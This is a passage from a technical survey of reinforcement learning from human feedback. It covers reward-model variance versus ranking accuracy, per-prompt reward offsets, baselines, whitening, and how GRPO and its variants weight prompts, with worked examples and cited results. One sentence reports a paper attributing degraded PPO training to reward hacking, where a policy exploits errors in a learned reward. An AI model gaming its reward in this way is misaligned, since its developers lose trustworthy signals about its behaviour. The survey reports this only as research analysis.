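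A reward model can rank responses accurately and still produce rewards with low variance. Suppose a policy returns A 50% of the time, B 49% and C 1%. One reward model scores the three responses 0, 1 and 1.1, and another scores them 0, 0.1 and 1.1. The order and range are the same, but the variance is 0.25 under the first model and only 0.013 under the second, which barely separates the two responses that the policy usually writes. Training on the first model can quickly raise the average reward by shifting probability from A to B, but then slows down because C scores only 0.1 more than B. If C is really far better, training on the second model may produce a better policy despite its slower start. Variance under the initial policy is therefore a better guide to how fast training begins than to how good the final policy will be.

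Razin and colleagues also prove that a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can train a policy much faster than a perfectly accurate one. The inaccurate model gives one good response a much higher reward than everything else and gets nearly all the other comparisons wrong. Training then only has to find that response, which takes time on the order of 1 divided by the response's initial probability. This proof uses a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response. Another theorem shows that which of two reward models works better can depend on the initial policy, because each model may give distinct rewards to responses that only one initial policy writes.

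*MMR1* (2025) proves that the expected improvement from a basic policy-gradient step is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. It extends the analysis to GRPO and uses it to choose training prompts whose responses differ more in reward.

### Testing the effect of variance

To test their theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with a policy-gradient method that uses the other responses to a prompt as the baseline. A strong reward model supplied the "true" reward in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on its preferences, drawing between 0% and 100% of the training pairs from the policy's own responses. They made a sixth by shrinking the differences between the true rewards while keeping the rewards in the same order, and put all the rewards on a common scale.

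| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, 0% of pairs from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the learned reward models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. After one pass, the correlation between a reward model's variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83, while the correlation for accuracy on the policy's own responses was −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

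These correlations come from only a few reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow. The negative correlation for accuracy therefore doesn't establish a general rule, and Razin and colleagues note that it varies with the set of reward models. Accuracy also matters more as training continues. With the learned reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall, while accurate models generally reached a given true reward at a lower KL divergence.

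A second experiment used four public reward models and several initial policies. No reward model was best for every policy. The least accurate of the four on RewardBench, a widely used test of ranking accuracy, had the highest variance with every policy. It produced the largest rise in the learned reward but not in the true reward.

Multiplying the rewards by a large number increases their variance, but Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that this didn't change the trends. When the variance is low, random sampling error can dominate the estimated gradient, and multiplying the rewards amplifies the error along with the signal. Many optimizers also adjust their steps to the typical size of recent gradients, which cancels much of a uniform change in scale when there is no KL penalty. A useful change would have to widen the gaps between the right responses relative to other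 gaps.

### Does accuracy predict best-of-n better than reinforcement learning?

Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is optimal for best-of-n, because it always picks the truly best of the n responses. Such a model isn't necessarily optimal for policy-gradient training, so we should expect ranking accuracy to predict best-of-n results better than policy-gradient results.

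*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models both for selecting responses and for training with PPO. For most prompts, its benchmark asks a reward model to pick the one correct response out of four. The paper used 113 reward models to select the best of 16 responses from Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, on tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. It then used 17 of the reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO and a β of 0.05. The Tulu model's average score before this training was 54.1.

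| Reward models | Benchmark score | Score with best-of-16 | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 from the Tulu family, matching prompts | 50–69 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 weak ones from the Tulu family | 6–42 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| 3 built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 69–73 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| 2 from the Tulu family, different prompts | 66–67 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

(The best-of-16 and PPO scores are averages over different sets of tests, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.)

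Very poor reward models gave bad results with both methods. Above a benchmark score of about 50, the nine matched models led to nearly the same result after PPO, but their best-of-16 results still differed by almost six points. The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-16 results, yet PPO with them improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points.

Malik and colleagues don't give an overall correlation for PPO, but their figures for the 17 reward models yield 0.72, compared with 0.92 for best-of-16. Without the three weak models, the correlations are −0.72 for PPO and 0.66 for best-of-16. The negative value comes largely from the five mismatched reward models, so it reflects which models the researchers included.

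Their explanation is that a reward model should come from the same family as the policy and be trained on prompts similar to those used for PPO. They therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than simply download the model. But this doesn't explain what goes wrong during training. Best-of-16 used responses from the same Tulu model that PPO started from, and the Llama-based reward models ranked those responses very well. The cause may be the sizes of their rewards or how they rank the new kinds of responses that the policy begins to write during training, and the experiment can't separate the two. It also used the same β for reward models whose scales may differ. Lowering β to 0.0325 for the Llama-based models didn't close the gap, but that reduced β by only about a third.

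The benchmark does measure reward sizes in one of its six parts, which covers questions with many correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model scores well there if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gaps among the correct ones. Best-of-n works even if the correct answers have very different rewards, but in reinforcement learning those differences would push the policy towards a single colour.

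More recent results are mixed, and reward models that perform similarly in best-of-n can perform differently in training. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) tested several reward models with a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy and used a larger reward model to judge the responses. Three of the tested models performed similarly in best-of-n, but two of those three quickly led to worse responses when used for PPO. The paper attributes this to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in the learned reward.

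*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, found the opposite pattern. The rank correlation between its benchmark and later performance was 0.37 for PPO and 0.26 for best-of-n. Both correlations are weak, and all the reported coefficients are multiples of 1/35, which is consistent with a ranking of six reward models. With so few models, a single pair swapping ranks could account for the difference.

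## Does it matter if all rewards for one prompt shift by a constant?

Reinforcement learning depends on how far apart the rewards for a prompt are, but in theory their overall level doesn't matter. Adding the same offset C(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt x doesn't change how well the rewards fit annotators' comparisons or which policy KL-penalized training aims for. In practice, several common steps in training and data selection make the offset matter.

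### Why the offset cancels

The Bradley–Terry loss uses only the difference between two rewards, and the offset drops out of it:

(r(x,y⁺) + C(x)) − (r(x,y⁻) + C(x)) = r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻).

Collecting more comparisons of this kind doesn't determine the offset, because it cancels in each one. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu et al., 2023) shows that the same holds when annotators rank several responses to one prompt.

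In the KL-penalized optimum, the offset C multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, because exp((r + C)/β) = exp(C/β) · exp(r/β). The normalizing constant Z(x) grows by this factor too, so the probabilities don't change.

In the policy gradient, the offset adds C(x) times the average of ∇ log π(y|x) over the policy's responses. Since π · ∇ log π = ∇π, this average is the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, which is zero because the sum is always 1. For the same reason, subtracting any baseline that depends only on the prompt leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The offset cancels only on average, so it still adds C(x) · ∇ log π(y|x) to the update from a single sampled response.

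In practice, reward models give responses to some prompts much higher scores on average than responses to others. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, a data set of rated responses, this share was 34% to 64% for six reward models and about zero for the human ratings. Much of this between-prompt variation remained when a fixed generic instruction replaced every prompt, so it must come partly from features that responses to the same prompt share, such as topic.

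### Two prompts in one batch

Suppose prompt 1 has two possible responses with rewards 0 and 1, and prompt 2 has two with rewards 10 and 11. The policy samples each response half the time. The better response has a reward 1 higher in both cases, so training should treat the two prompts alike.

A common way to compute advantages is to subtract the batch's average reward from each reward. If the batch contains all four responses, the average is 5.5, and the advantages are −5.5 and −4.5 for prompt 1, and 4.5 and 5.5 for prompt 2. The update pushes down the probability of both responses to prompt 1 and pushes up the probability of both responses to prompt 2.

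This adds noise but no bias. Take prompt 1, and let the only parameter be the log-odds of its better response against its worse one. The gradient of log π is then 0.5 for the better response and −0.5 for the worse. Sampling the better response changes the log-odds by −4.5 × 0.5 = −2.25, which is the wrong direction, and sampling the worse one changes them by −5.5 × −0.5 = 2.75. The average is 0.25. With prompt 1's own average of 0.5 as the baseline, every sample would give exactly 0.25. The batch average thus gives the right update in the long run, but single samples scatter around it by 2.5, and it takes about 100 of them to bring the noise in their average down to the size of the signal. (A batch average also includes the response's own reward. With N independently sampled responses, this shrinks the average update by a factor of 1 − 1/N without changing its direction.)

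Dividing by the batch's standard deviation causes a more lasting problem. If one prompt's responses have rewards of 0 and 1 and another's have 10 and 11, the standard deviation is about 5.0, so the gap of 1 within each prompt shrinks to 0.2. If both prompts had the same offset, the rewards would be 0, 1, 0 and 1, the standard deviation would be 0.5, and each gap would grow to 2. The annotators' preferences are the same in both cases, but the gap differs tenfold relative to the KL penalty. The effective strength of the penalty therefore depends on which prompts share a batch.

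If the developer clips rewards at a maximum of 5, both responses to prompt 2 get 5 and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, while prompt 1 is unaffected. Subtracting 5.5 and then clipping rewards to between −5 and 5 would preserve only half of each prompt's reward gap. Clipping after subtracting each prompt's own average would leave both gaps intact.

### Critics, curves and cut-offs

PPO usually estimates the baseline with a second network, the critic, which learns to predict the reward. Wu and colleagues prove that two reward models that differ only by offsets can produce different PPO updates if the critic starts from the same parameters in both cases. The advantages would match only if the critic's prediction for each prompt also shifted by C(x), which it hasn't learned to do at the start of training. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022),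 OpenAI's InstructGPT team initialized the critic from the reward model, so its early predictions probably already partly reflect the offsets.

A critic that misses an offset can also bias training. PPO's usual estimator multiplies the gap between the final reward and the critic's prediction by a constant factor for each token between a choice and the end of the response. Suppose the factor is 0.95 and the critic's predictions are 10 too low throughout a response. A token that ends the response gets an undeserved advantage of 10, while a token with 20 more to follow gets only 3.6. Training then favors shorter responses, or longer ones if the offset is negative, although the annotators' choices support neither. With a factor of 1, every token gets the same 10 and this bias disappears. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) tested several factors on a 7-billion-parameter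 Llama model and got the highest rewards with a factor of 1, but they did not examine offsets separately.

Any non-linear transformation of the reward also makes the offset matter again, as Wang and colleagues point out. The offset cancels only if a gap between 0 and 1 is the same size after the transformation as a gap between 10 and 11. Only linear functions do this for every gap and every offset. For instance, a log-sigmoid without centering reduces prompt 1's gap to 0.38 and prompt 2's to 0.00003.

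A constant shift can also matter when a threshold decides which reward model scores a response. Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models with one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness. According to *Llama 2* (2023), a response received its safety score if the prompt was tagged as risky or if that score was below 0.15, and its helpfulness score otherwise. Two responses to the same untagged prompt could therefore get their scores from different reward models. An offset in the helpfulness scores would then shift only one of the two scores, and could reverse their order.

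The same problem arises when developers compare prompts by their rewards, for example to find those a policy handles badly. Average rewards of 0.5 on prompt 1 and 10.5 on prompt 2 don't show that the policy handles prompt 2 better. Comparing two policies on the same prompts avoids this problem, because both averages contain the same offsets.

### What each remedy removes

The InstructGPT paper subtracts one constant from all rewards so that answers written by annotators score 0 on average. This sets the overall level of the rewards but leaves the difference of 10 between the two prompts in the example. Subtracting a moving average of all past rewards also leaves that difference.

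Whitening subtracts the batch's average reward and divides by the batch's standard deviation. Meta whitened the Llama 2 rewards to make training more stable and to balance them against the KL penalty. Whitening removes a shift and scale shared by all prompts, but differences between the prompts' average rewards still inflate the standard deviation. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes a variant that adds the average back after the division, so the shared shift remains. This variant turns the example's rewards into 4.4, 4.6, 6.4 and 6.6.

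A third approach constrains the reward model during its training. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) adds a penalty that pulls scores towards zero, because the scores had fluctuated widely. If the penalty is the sum of the squared rewards of the two responses in a pair, it equals 2m² + d²/2, where m is the average of the two rewards and d is the difference between them. The comparison loss doesn't depend on m, so the penalty can push m to zero for every pair, which fixes the offset. It also shrinks d, which the comparisons were meant to determine. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends subtracting the policy's average reward for each prompt and treats a penalty on non-zero average rewards, available in the TRL training library, as a way to implement this. The two are not equivalent, because the penalty acts only while the reward model trains, so offsets can remain on new prompts and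 the average can drift as the policy changes.

Subtracting a baseline computed from other responses to the same prompt removes the offset C(x) exactly. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, sample several responses from the base policy before training and subtract their average reward from the reward of each new response. A single response would also cancel C(x), but the baseline would be noisy. With GPT-4 as the judge, their 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against a PPO-trained model exceeded its loss rate by 7 to 27 percentage points on four tests.

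Shen and colleagues also argue that subtracting the baseline reduces the influence of prompts on which the reward model is unreliable. However, their baseline is fixed before training and depends only on the prompt, so it can't change the optimal policy or the average gradient. The gains must have come from less noise or from other parts of the algorithm. For example, they also divide rewards by a running standard deviation. Removing the offsets lowers this standard deviation, which may have weakened the effective KL penalty.

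Leave-one-out baselines instead use the policy's current responses, averaging the rewards of the other responses to the same prompt. Lambert notes that the gradient estimate is unbiased because a response doesn't contribute to its own baseline. Subtracting the average reward of all K responses, as GRPO does, gives the same advantages multiplied by (K − 1)/K. Ahmadian and colleagues report that the leave-one-out method consistently beat PPO. They argue that a language model starts training with most of its probability on a few likely tokens, so gradients are less noisy than in other uses of reinforcement learning and a critic rarely justifies the bias it adds.

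Wu and colleagues' pairwise method, P3O, samples two responses and weights the update by the difference between their rewards:

average of ½ · (r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)) · (∇ log π(y₁|x) − ∇ log π(y₂|x)).

P3O's update is derived from the ordinary policy gradient by using the policy's average reward as the baseline and writing that average as the expected reward of a second sampled response. Before P3O adds clipping and corrections for slightly outdated samples, the formula is identical to leave-one-out with K = 2. The update is still cardinal, because doubling the reward gap between the two responses doubles the update. GPT-4 preferred P3O's responses to PPO's 57% of the time on a dialogue task. But P3O also treats the whole response as one action, while PPO updates token by token, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of removing offsets.

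| Method | Prompt 1 (0 and 1) | Prompt 2 (10 and 11) | Offsets removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One constant, here 5.5 | −5.5, −4.5 | 4.5, 5.5 | Only a level shared by all prompts |
| Batch whitening | −1.1, −0.9 | 0.9, 1.1 | Only a level shared by all prompts |
| Average of baseline responses | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, 0.5 | All |
| Leave-one-out or pairwise | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | All |

(The third row assumes that the baseline responses average 0.5 and 10.5.)

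A well-trained critic may do about as well as these exact remedies. In *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, Li, Fu and Guo (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against one reward model with several algorithms. PPO with a critic won 52.9% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark and leave-one-out won 50.8%, with error margins of about two points. Their length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2.0 were 35.6% and 35.9%.

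### When the level of a prompt's rewards is useful

Removing offsets is right for training a policy, because the policy has to answer every prompt it gets, and the overall quality of the answers to one prompt is no help in choosing between them. Offsets can matter to someone selecting training data from many prompts, who can drop a prompt whose responses are all poor.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on 378 prompts with four human-rated responses each, keeping the 30% of responses with the highest rewards. The responses selected by the six reward models had average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then subtracted from each reward the average reward of twelve other responses to the same prompt. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but lowered the average rating of the selected responses by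 0.07 to 0.33 points. The largest drop came from a reward model trained only on pairwise comparisons, even though its training loss didn't determine the offsets. A plausible reason is that the network learns features of good responses that carry over from one prompt to another.

The levels are still unreliable. For five of the six models, a cut-off that kept 30% of responses in one half of this data kept 46% to 60% of those in HelpSteer2. A preliminary test also found no difference between models fine-tuned on data selected with the subtraction and those fine-tuned on data selected without it.

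To make the levels trustworthy, developers need data that determine them, such as people's ratings of responses on an absolute scale. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models on the rating differences within each prompt, and gave some of them the prompt's average rating as an additional target. Among models with 1.7 billion parameters, those with this target selected responses rated 0.12 points higher than those without it, but ranked fewer pairs within a prompt correctly (75.3% compared with 76.1%).

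Annotators can also compare responses to different prompts. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the outcome then depends on r(x₁,y₁) − r(x₂,y₂), which includes the difference between the two prompts' offsets. If a chain of such comparisons connects all the prompts, only one constant shared by all prompts remains undetermined. Sun and colleagues find no theoretical reason to restrict comparisons to a single prompt and argue that comparing across prompts can produce better reward models. Wu and colleagues advise against comparing rewards across prompts, but their warning concerns reward models trained only on comparisons within a prompt. The harder problem is interpreting the annotators' answers, because annotators have to supply their own standard for judging, for example, whether a good poem is better than a mediocre bug fix.

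### Prompts with unequal gaps

Even without offsets, a prompt's contribution to the shared update grows in proportion to the gaps between its rewards. Dividing all rewards by the same batch standard deviation doesn't change this.

Unlike offsets, reward gaps between responses to the same prompt are based on the comparisons, but they measure how much annotators agree rather than how important the difference is. Wang and colleagues give an example in which one response beats a reference answer 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model puts their rewards 2.3 apart, though people would see little difference between the two responses if the reference is already good. Suppose that on a second prompt, about a medical symptom, 70% of annotators prefer the safer of two answers, which gives a gap of only 0.85. If the policy is equally likely to write either response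 to each prompt, the first prompt contributes 2.7 times as much to the update as the second, even if the second matters far more to users.

Comparisons across prompts wouldn't settle this, since they also record only how often people choose one response over another. The developer has to decide how much each prompt should count. Dividing each prompt's rewards by their own spread would give the two prompts equal weight, but it would give the same weight to a prompt whose responses hardly differ.

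## What does dividing by the spread of a group do?

GRPO divides rewards by the spread of their group in this way. DeepSeek introduced the method in 2024 to train models on mathematics, and it has since become a standard choice for reasoning tasks.

### The advantage, step by step

The policy writes a group of G responses to a prompt, and the reward model or an automatic checker scores each one. GRPO computes the group's mean reward and its standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The advantage of a response is

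advantage = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Suppose responses A, B and C from the running example form a group. Their rewards of 0, 1 and 3 have a mean of 1.33, so they differ from the mean by −1.33, −0.33 and 1.67. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation of 1.25 gives the advantages in the first row.

| Rewards of A, B, C | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
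| 0, 1, 3 | 1.33 | 1.25 | −1.07, −0.27, 1.34 |
| 5, 15, 35 | 18.33 | 12.47 | −1.07, −0.27, 1.34 |
| 0, 1, 10 | 3.67 | 4.50 | −0.82, −0.59, 1.41 |

The second row applies the affine transformation 10r + 5. The 5 disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean, and the 10 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. This works even if every prompt has its own a and b. Leave-one-out baselines remove only the offset b. With GRPO, a developer can also multiply a reward model's scores by 10 without weakening the KL penalty, provided that the penalty is a separate term in the loss. (Implementations add a small constant ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the invariance to scale is very slightly inexact.)

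The stretch in the third row keeps the order but changes the advantages, so GRPO is cardinal. The advantages depend on the ratio between the gaps in reward. B always ranks second, yet its advantage can lie anywhere from −0.71, when its reward is barely above A's, to 0.71, when it is barely below C's. C's advantage can't exceed √(G−1), however high its reward, which is 1.41 for a group of three and 2.65 for a group of eight. This limits how much a single extremely high reward can affect the update. A group of two has only one gap, so the advantages are −1 and 1 whenever the rewards differ, and GRPO uses only the order.

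### Small gaps count as much as large ones

The drawback of this invariance is that prompts with very different reward gaps can get the same advantages. Suppose the two responses to one prompt have rewards of 0 and 0.01, and the two responses to another have rewards of 0 and 5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 50.2% of annotators would choose the better response to the first prompt, and 99.3% would choose the better response to the second. GRPO assigns advantages of −1 and 1 in both cases. Without the division, the second prompt would have 500 times the weight of the first.

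A gap of 0.01 is probably noise in the reward model, but GRPO trains on it at full strength. An overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), notes that dividing by a small standard deviation can make gradients unstable. The advantages stay within the limit of √(G−1), so the greater danger is that many updates follow noise, rather than that one update becomes enormous. On the other hand, the division keeps a prompt with widely spread scores from dominating the batch. Some evening out may be welcome if reward sizes measure agreement among annotators rather than importance, but GRPO evens out all differences in spread between prompts.

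### The case against the division, and a defence

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object to the division on tasks with right and wrong answers. When a question is very easy or very hard, almost all responses get the same reward, so the standard deviation is small and dividing by it gives the question more weight. They call this a difficulty bias and point out that other reinforcement learning methods usually normalize over a whole batch, which treats all questions alike. Their variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), keeps the subtraction and drops the division, which makes it the leave-one-out method multiplied by a constant.

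The bias is easy to misread as a claim that GRPO learns most from extreme questions. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show otherwise. If k of G responses are correct, a GRPO step on that prompt equals

(√(k(G−k))/G) · (average ∇ log π of the correct responses − average ∇ log π of the wrong ones).

The first factor is the group's standard deviation in GRPO and the square of that in Dr. GRPO. With eight responses, GRPO's factor is 0.50 if four are correct and 0.33 if one is. Dr. GRPO's factor is 0.25 in the first case and 0.11 in the second. Other things being equal, both methods move the policy most when the group splits evenly, but the difference between even and uneven groups is proportionally smaller in GRPO.

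Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, and found that wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO. This is little evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, because Dr. GRPO also removes the division by response length, which had reduced the penalty on long wrong answers.

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend the division as a way of choosing step sizes. Gradient methods can safely take longer steps where the objective curves less. For a prompt with 0/1 rewards, Ge and colleagues prove that the variance of the rewards limits the curvature, so a prompt with a small standard deviation tolerates a longer step, and dividing by the standard deviation lengthens the step. Their guarantee for GRPO is better than the one for the method without the division if the standard deviation,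 averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4, which is its value at a success probability of 20% or 80%.

In experiments on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards worked better than not dividing or dividing by a standard deviation shared across prompts. The gains appeared in the middle of training, when the variance had come to differ between prompts. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the differences between the methods were not statistically significant.

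The theory also assumes that each question has only one correct response and that the gradients of different prompts are orthogonal, so improving the answer to one prompt never worsens the answer to another. Under the second assumption, the weights affect only how fast the policy improves on each prompt. The objection is strongest when prompts compete, because the weights then determine which prompts the policy learns to solve.

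### With 0/1 rewards, only the weighting of prompts remains

A checker that marks answers right or wrong gives only two rewards, 1 and 0. Any transformation that keeps 1 above 0 is equivalent to shifting the rewards and multiplying them by a positive number, which doesn't change GRPO's advantages. The difference between ordinal and cardinal use therefore disappears within a prompt, but methods can still weight prompts differently.

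Davis and Recht (2025) derive these weights in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* Let p be the probability that the policy's response to a prompt is correct. They show that several popular methods perform gradient ascent on the average, over prompts, of h(p) for some increasing function h, and that the methods differ in h.

The derivation considers one response out of M. Its weight in the update is b if it is correct and a if it is wrong, where both may depend on how many of the other M − 1 responses are correct. Holding that number fixed, we can average the update over everything the policy might write. Since π · ∇ log π = ∇π, and the probabilities of the correct responses add up to p, the average is

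b · ∇p + a · ∇(1 − p) = (b − a) · ∇p.

The gradient of h(p) is h′(p) · ∇p by the chain rule. The method therefore performs gradient ascent on h(p), where the slope h′(p) is the average of b − a over the possible numbers of other correct responses.

**REINFORCE**, the original policy-gradient method, uses a weight of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, so b − a = 1 and h(p) = p.

Fine-tuning on correct samples draws responses until it has a fixed number of correct ones, then raises the probability of those correct responses. If the model answers correctly with probability p, each correct response y appears among the correct ones with probability π(y|x)/p. The average of ∇ log π(y|x) over correct responses is therefore ∇p/p, which is the gradient of log p.

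When rewards are 0 or 1 and the group is large enough for its sample mean and standard deviation to match the true values, GRPO subtracts p, the probability of a correct response, from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, √(p(1−p)). The weight on a correct response then exceeds the weight on a wrong one by 1/√(p(1−p)), which is the slope of 2·arcsin(√p) as a function of p.

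**Dividing by the variance** instead gives a slope of 1/(p(1−p)), which belongs to the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)).

| Method | h(p) | h′(0.5) | h′(0.01) | h′(0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on correct samples | log p | 2 | 100 | 1.01 |
| GRPO | 2·arcsin(√p) | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Division by the variance | log(p/(1−p)) | 4 | 101 | 101 |

Only the ratios within a row matter, because changing the learning rate can make up for a constant factor. Dr. GRPO has the same h as REINFORCE, up to such a factor. GRPO gives the same weight to a gain on a prompt the model almost always solves as to an equal gain on one it almost never solves, while fine-tuning on correct samples favors only the prompt it almost never solves.

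These weights determine how large a loss on one prompt a gain on another can offset. Suppose a change to the model would raise the success probability on a hard prompt from 1% to 2% but lower it on another prompt from 50%. REINFORCE's objective improves only if the second prompt loses less than 1 percentage point. The limit is about 4 points for GRPO's objective, 17 for the log-odds, and 25 for log p, where doubling one probability makes up for halving another.

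### Groups of eight are not large groups

A group often has only 8 or 16 responses, which considerably reduces the extra weight on hard prompts. If the policy solves a prompt 1% of the time, all the responses are wrong in 92% of groups of eight. GRPO's advantages are then all zero, so the prompt contributes nothing. When one response is correct, its advantage is 2.65, the maximum for a group of eight. It would be 9.95 if calculated with the true success probability instead of the group's success rate. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that, among groups with both right and wrong answers, GRPO underestimates the advantage of correct responses to hard prompts, and that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove this error.

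Davis and Recht's formula also covers small groups. The table shows each method's weight at a 1% success probability divided by its weight at 50%.

| Method | Very large group | Group of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on correct samples | 50 | 3.9 |
| GRPO | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| Division by the variance | 25 | 2.0 |

(For a group of 8, fine-tuning averages over whatever correct responses there are and skips the prompt if there are none.)

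With eight responses, GRPO is therefore much closer to maximizing the plain success probability than the arcsine formula suggests. A large ε in the denominator has a similar effect. It makes the divisor nearly the same for every prompt, so the division changes little.

Bay and Yearick give an approximation for moderate p. In a group of G, the average GRPO step is the large-group step multiplied by

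1 − 1/(8·G·p·(1−p)).

Reaching 95% of the large-group step takes 11 responses at p = 0.5 and 69 at p = 0.05. The approximation overestimates the step for hard prompts in small groups. At p = 0.05 and G = 8, it gives 67%, while the exact figure is 54%.

They applied their formulas to Big-Math, a collection of about 216,000 problems that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had tried 64 times each. They estimated that in 44% of groups of eight answers, the answers would be all correct or all wrong. With very large groups, problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would account for 24.7% of the total step size under GRPO and 13.9% under Dr. GRPO. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 17.0% and 14.3%.

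DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards unanimous groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full. Unanimous groups contribute nothing to GRPO's update, so replacing them with groups from new prompts rescales the average update without changing how it weighs prompts. Bay and Yearick nevertheless present DAPO as a third way of handling the standard deviation, alongside keeping and dropping the division. Replacing the groups makes the batch less noisy but requires generating more responses.

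### Is there a right way to weigh prompts?

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any other h to the identity, h(p) = p. With a single prompt, every increasing h describes the same problem. With many prompts and a policy flexible enough to solve all of them, every increasing h has the same solution, which is to answer each prompt correctly every time. They compare the debate over GRPO and REINFORCE to the debate over two standard loss functions for classifiers, which lead to similar classifiers given enough data. But they allow that h may affect the course of training, and they find its practical effect hard to guess when there are many prompts.

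This argument, like the claim that unpenalized reinforcement learning needs only the order of rewards, describes the end of training for a policy with unlimited capacity. The Llama model failed all 64 tries on 4.0% of the Big-Math problems. When a policy has not reached that end point, h affects which prompts improve first and, if prompts compete, which ones the policy learns to solve.

Bay and Yearick simulated the effect on speed. They gave each of 6,000 prompts its own one-parameter policy, started the policies at success rates drawn from Big-Math and trained them for 150 steps with groups of eight. GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of the prompts to 0.99, compared with 0.88 for Dr. GRPO. The prompts shared no parameters, so neither method had to give up progress on one prompt to improve on another. Some of GRPO's lead may also come from taking longer steps on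 every prompt. The standard deviation of 0/1 rewards is at most 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every update unless the developer lowers the learning rate.

If the goal is to maximize the average success rate on prompts like those in training, the identity, h(p) = p, matches it directly. Using another h then needs a practical justification, such as faster progress on hard prompts. A different goal can call for a different h. For example, if the goal is to get at least one correct answer in k tries, the matching h is 1 − (1−p)^k, the chance of doing so.

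### Later work on the arcsine objective

Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, derived the same arcsine function independently. Statisticians have long used it to analyze proportions because it evens out sampling error. With a fixed number of tries, an estimate of p is noisiest near 50%, whereas an estimate of 2·arcsin(√p) is about equally noisy at any p not too close to 0 or 1. This is convenient for measuring success rates, but it doesn't make the function a better objective to maximize.

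Thrampoulidis and colleagues also use the derivation to construct a method for a chosen h. A developer can compute leave-one-out advantages and multiply them by h′ at the group's observed success rate. It is also possible to start with a method and find its h. For example, some developers multiply GRPO's advantages by the share of wrong answers to concentrate training on hard prompts. In large groups this changes the slope of h to √((1−p)/p), which is 9.9 at p = 0.01, 1 at p = 0.5 and 0.1 at p = 0.99, so nearly solved prompts no longer get the extra weight that GRPO gives them.

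Prompt selection is another way to set the weights. Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026) show in *Prompts Live on an Arc* that a prompt's sampling frequency multiplies its h′. Doubling the number of hard prompts in each batch has the same average effect as doubling their advantages, and also gives the policy more chances to find a correct answer.

The KL penalty needs more care under GRPO than under methods that maximize the average reward. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that subtracting the penalty from the reward before GRPO's normalization changes the objective, because the penalty alters the group's mean and standard deviation. Suppose both responses in a group of two are correct and their penalties are 0.01 and 0.02. The rewards become 0.99 and 0.98, and GRPO turns them into advantages of 1 and −1. If the penalty's coefficient β were ten times smaller,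 the rewards would be 0.999 and 0.998, but the advantages would be the same. If one of the responses were wrong, the original penalties would have no effect, since the correct response would still have an advantage of 1. Yao and colleagues therefore compute the advantages from the checker's rewards alone and subtract the penalty afterwards.

### Several rewards in one group

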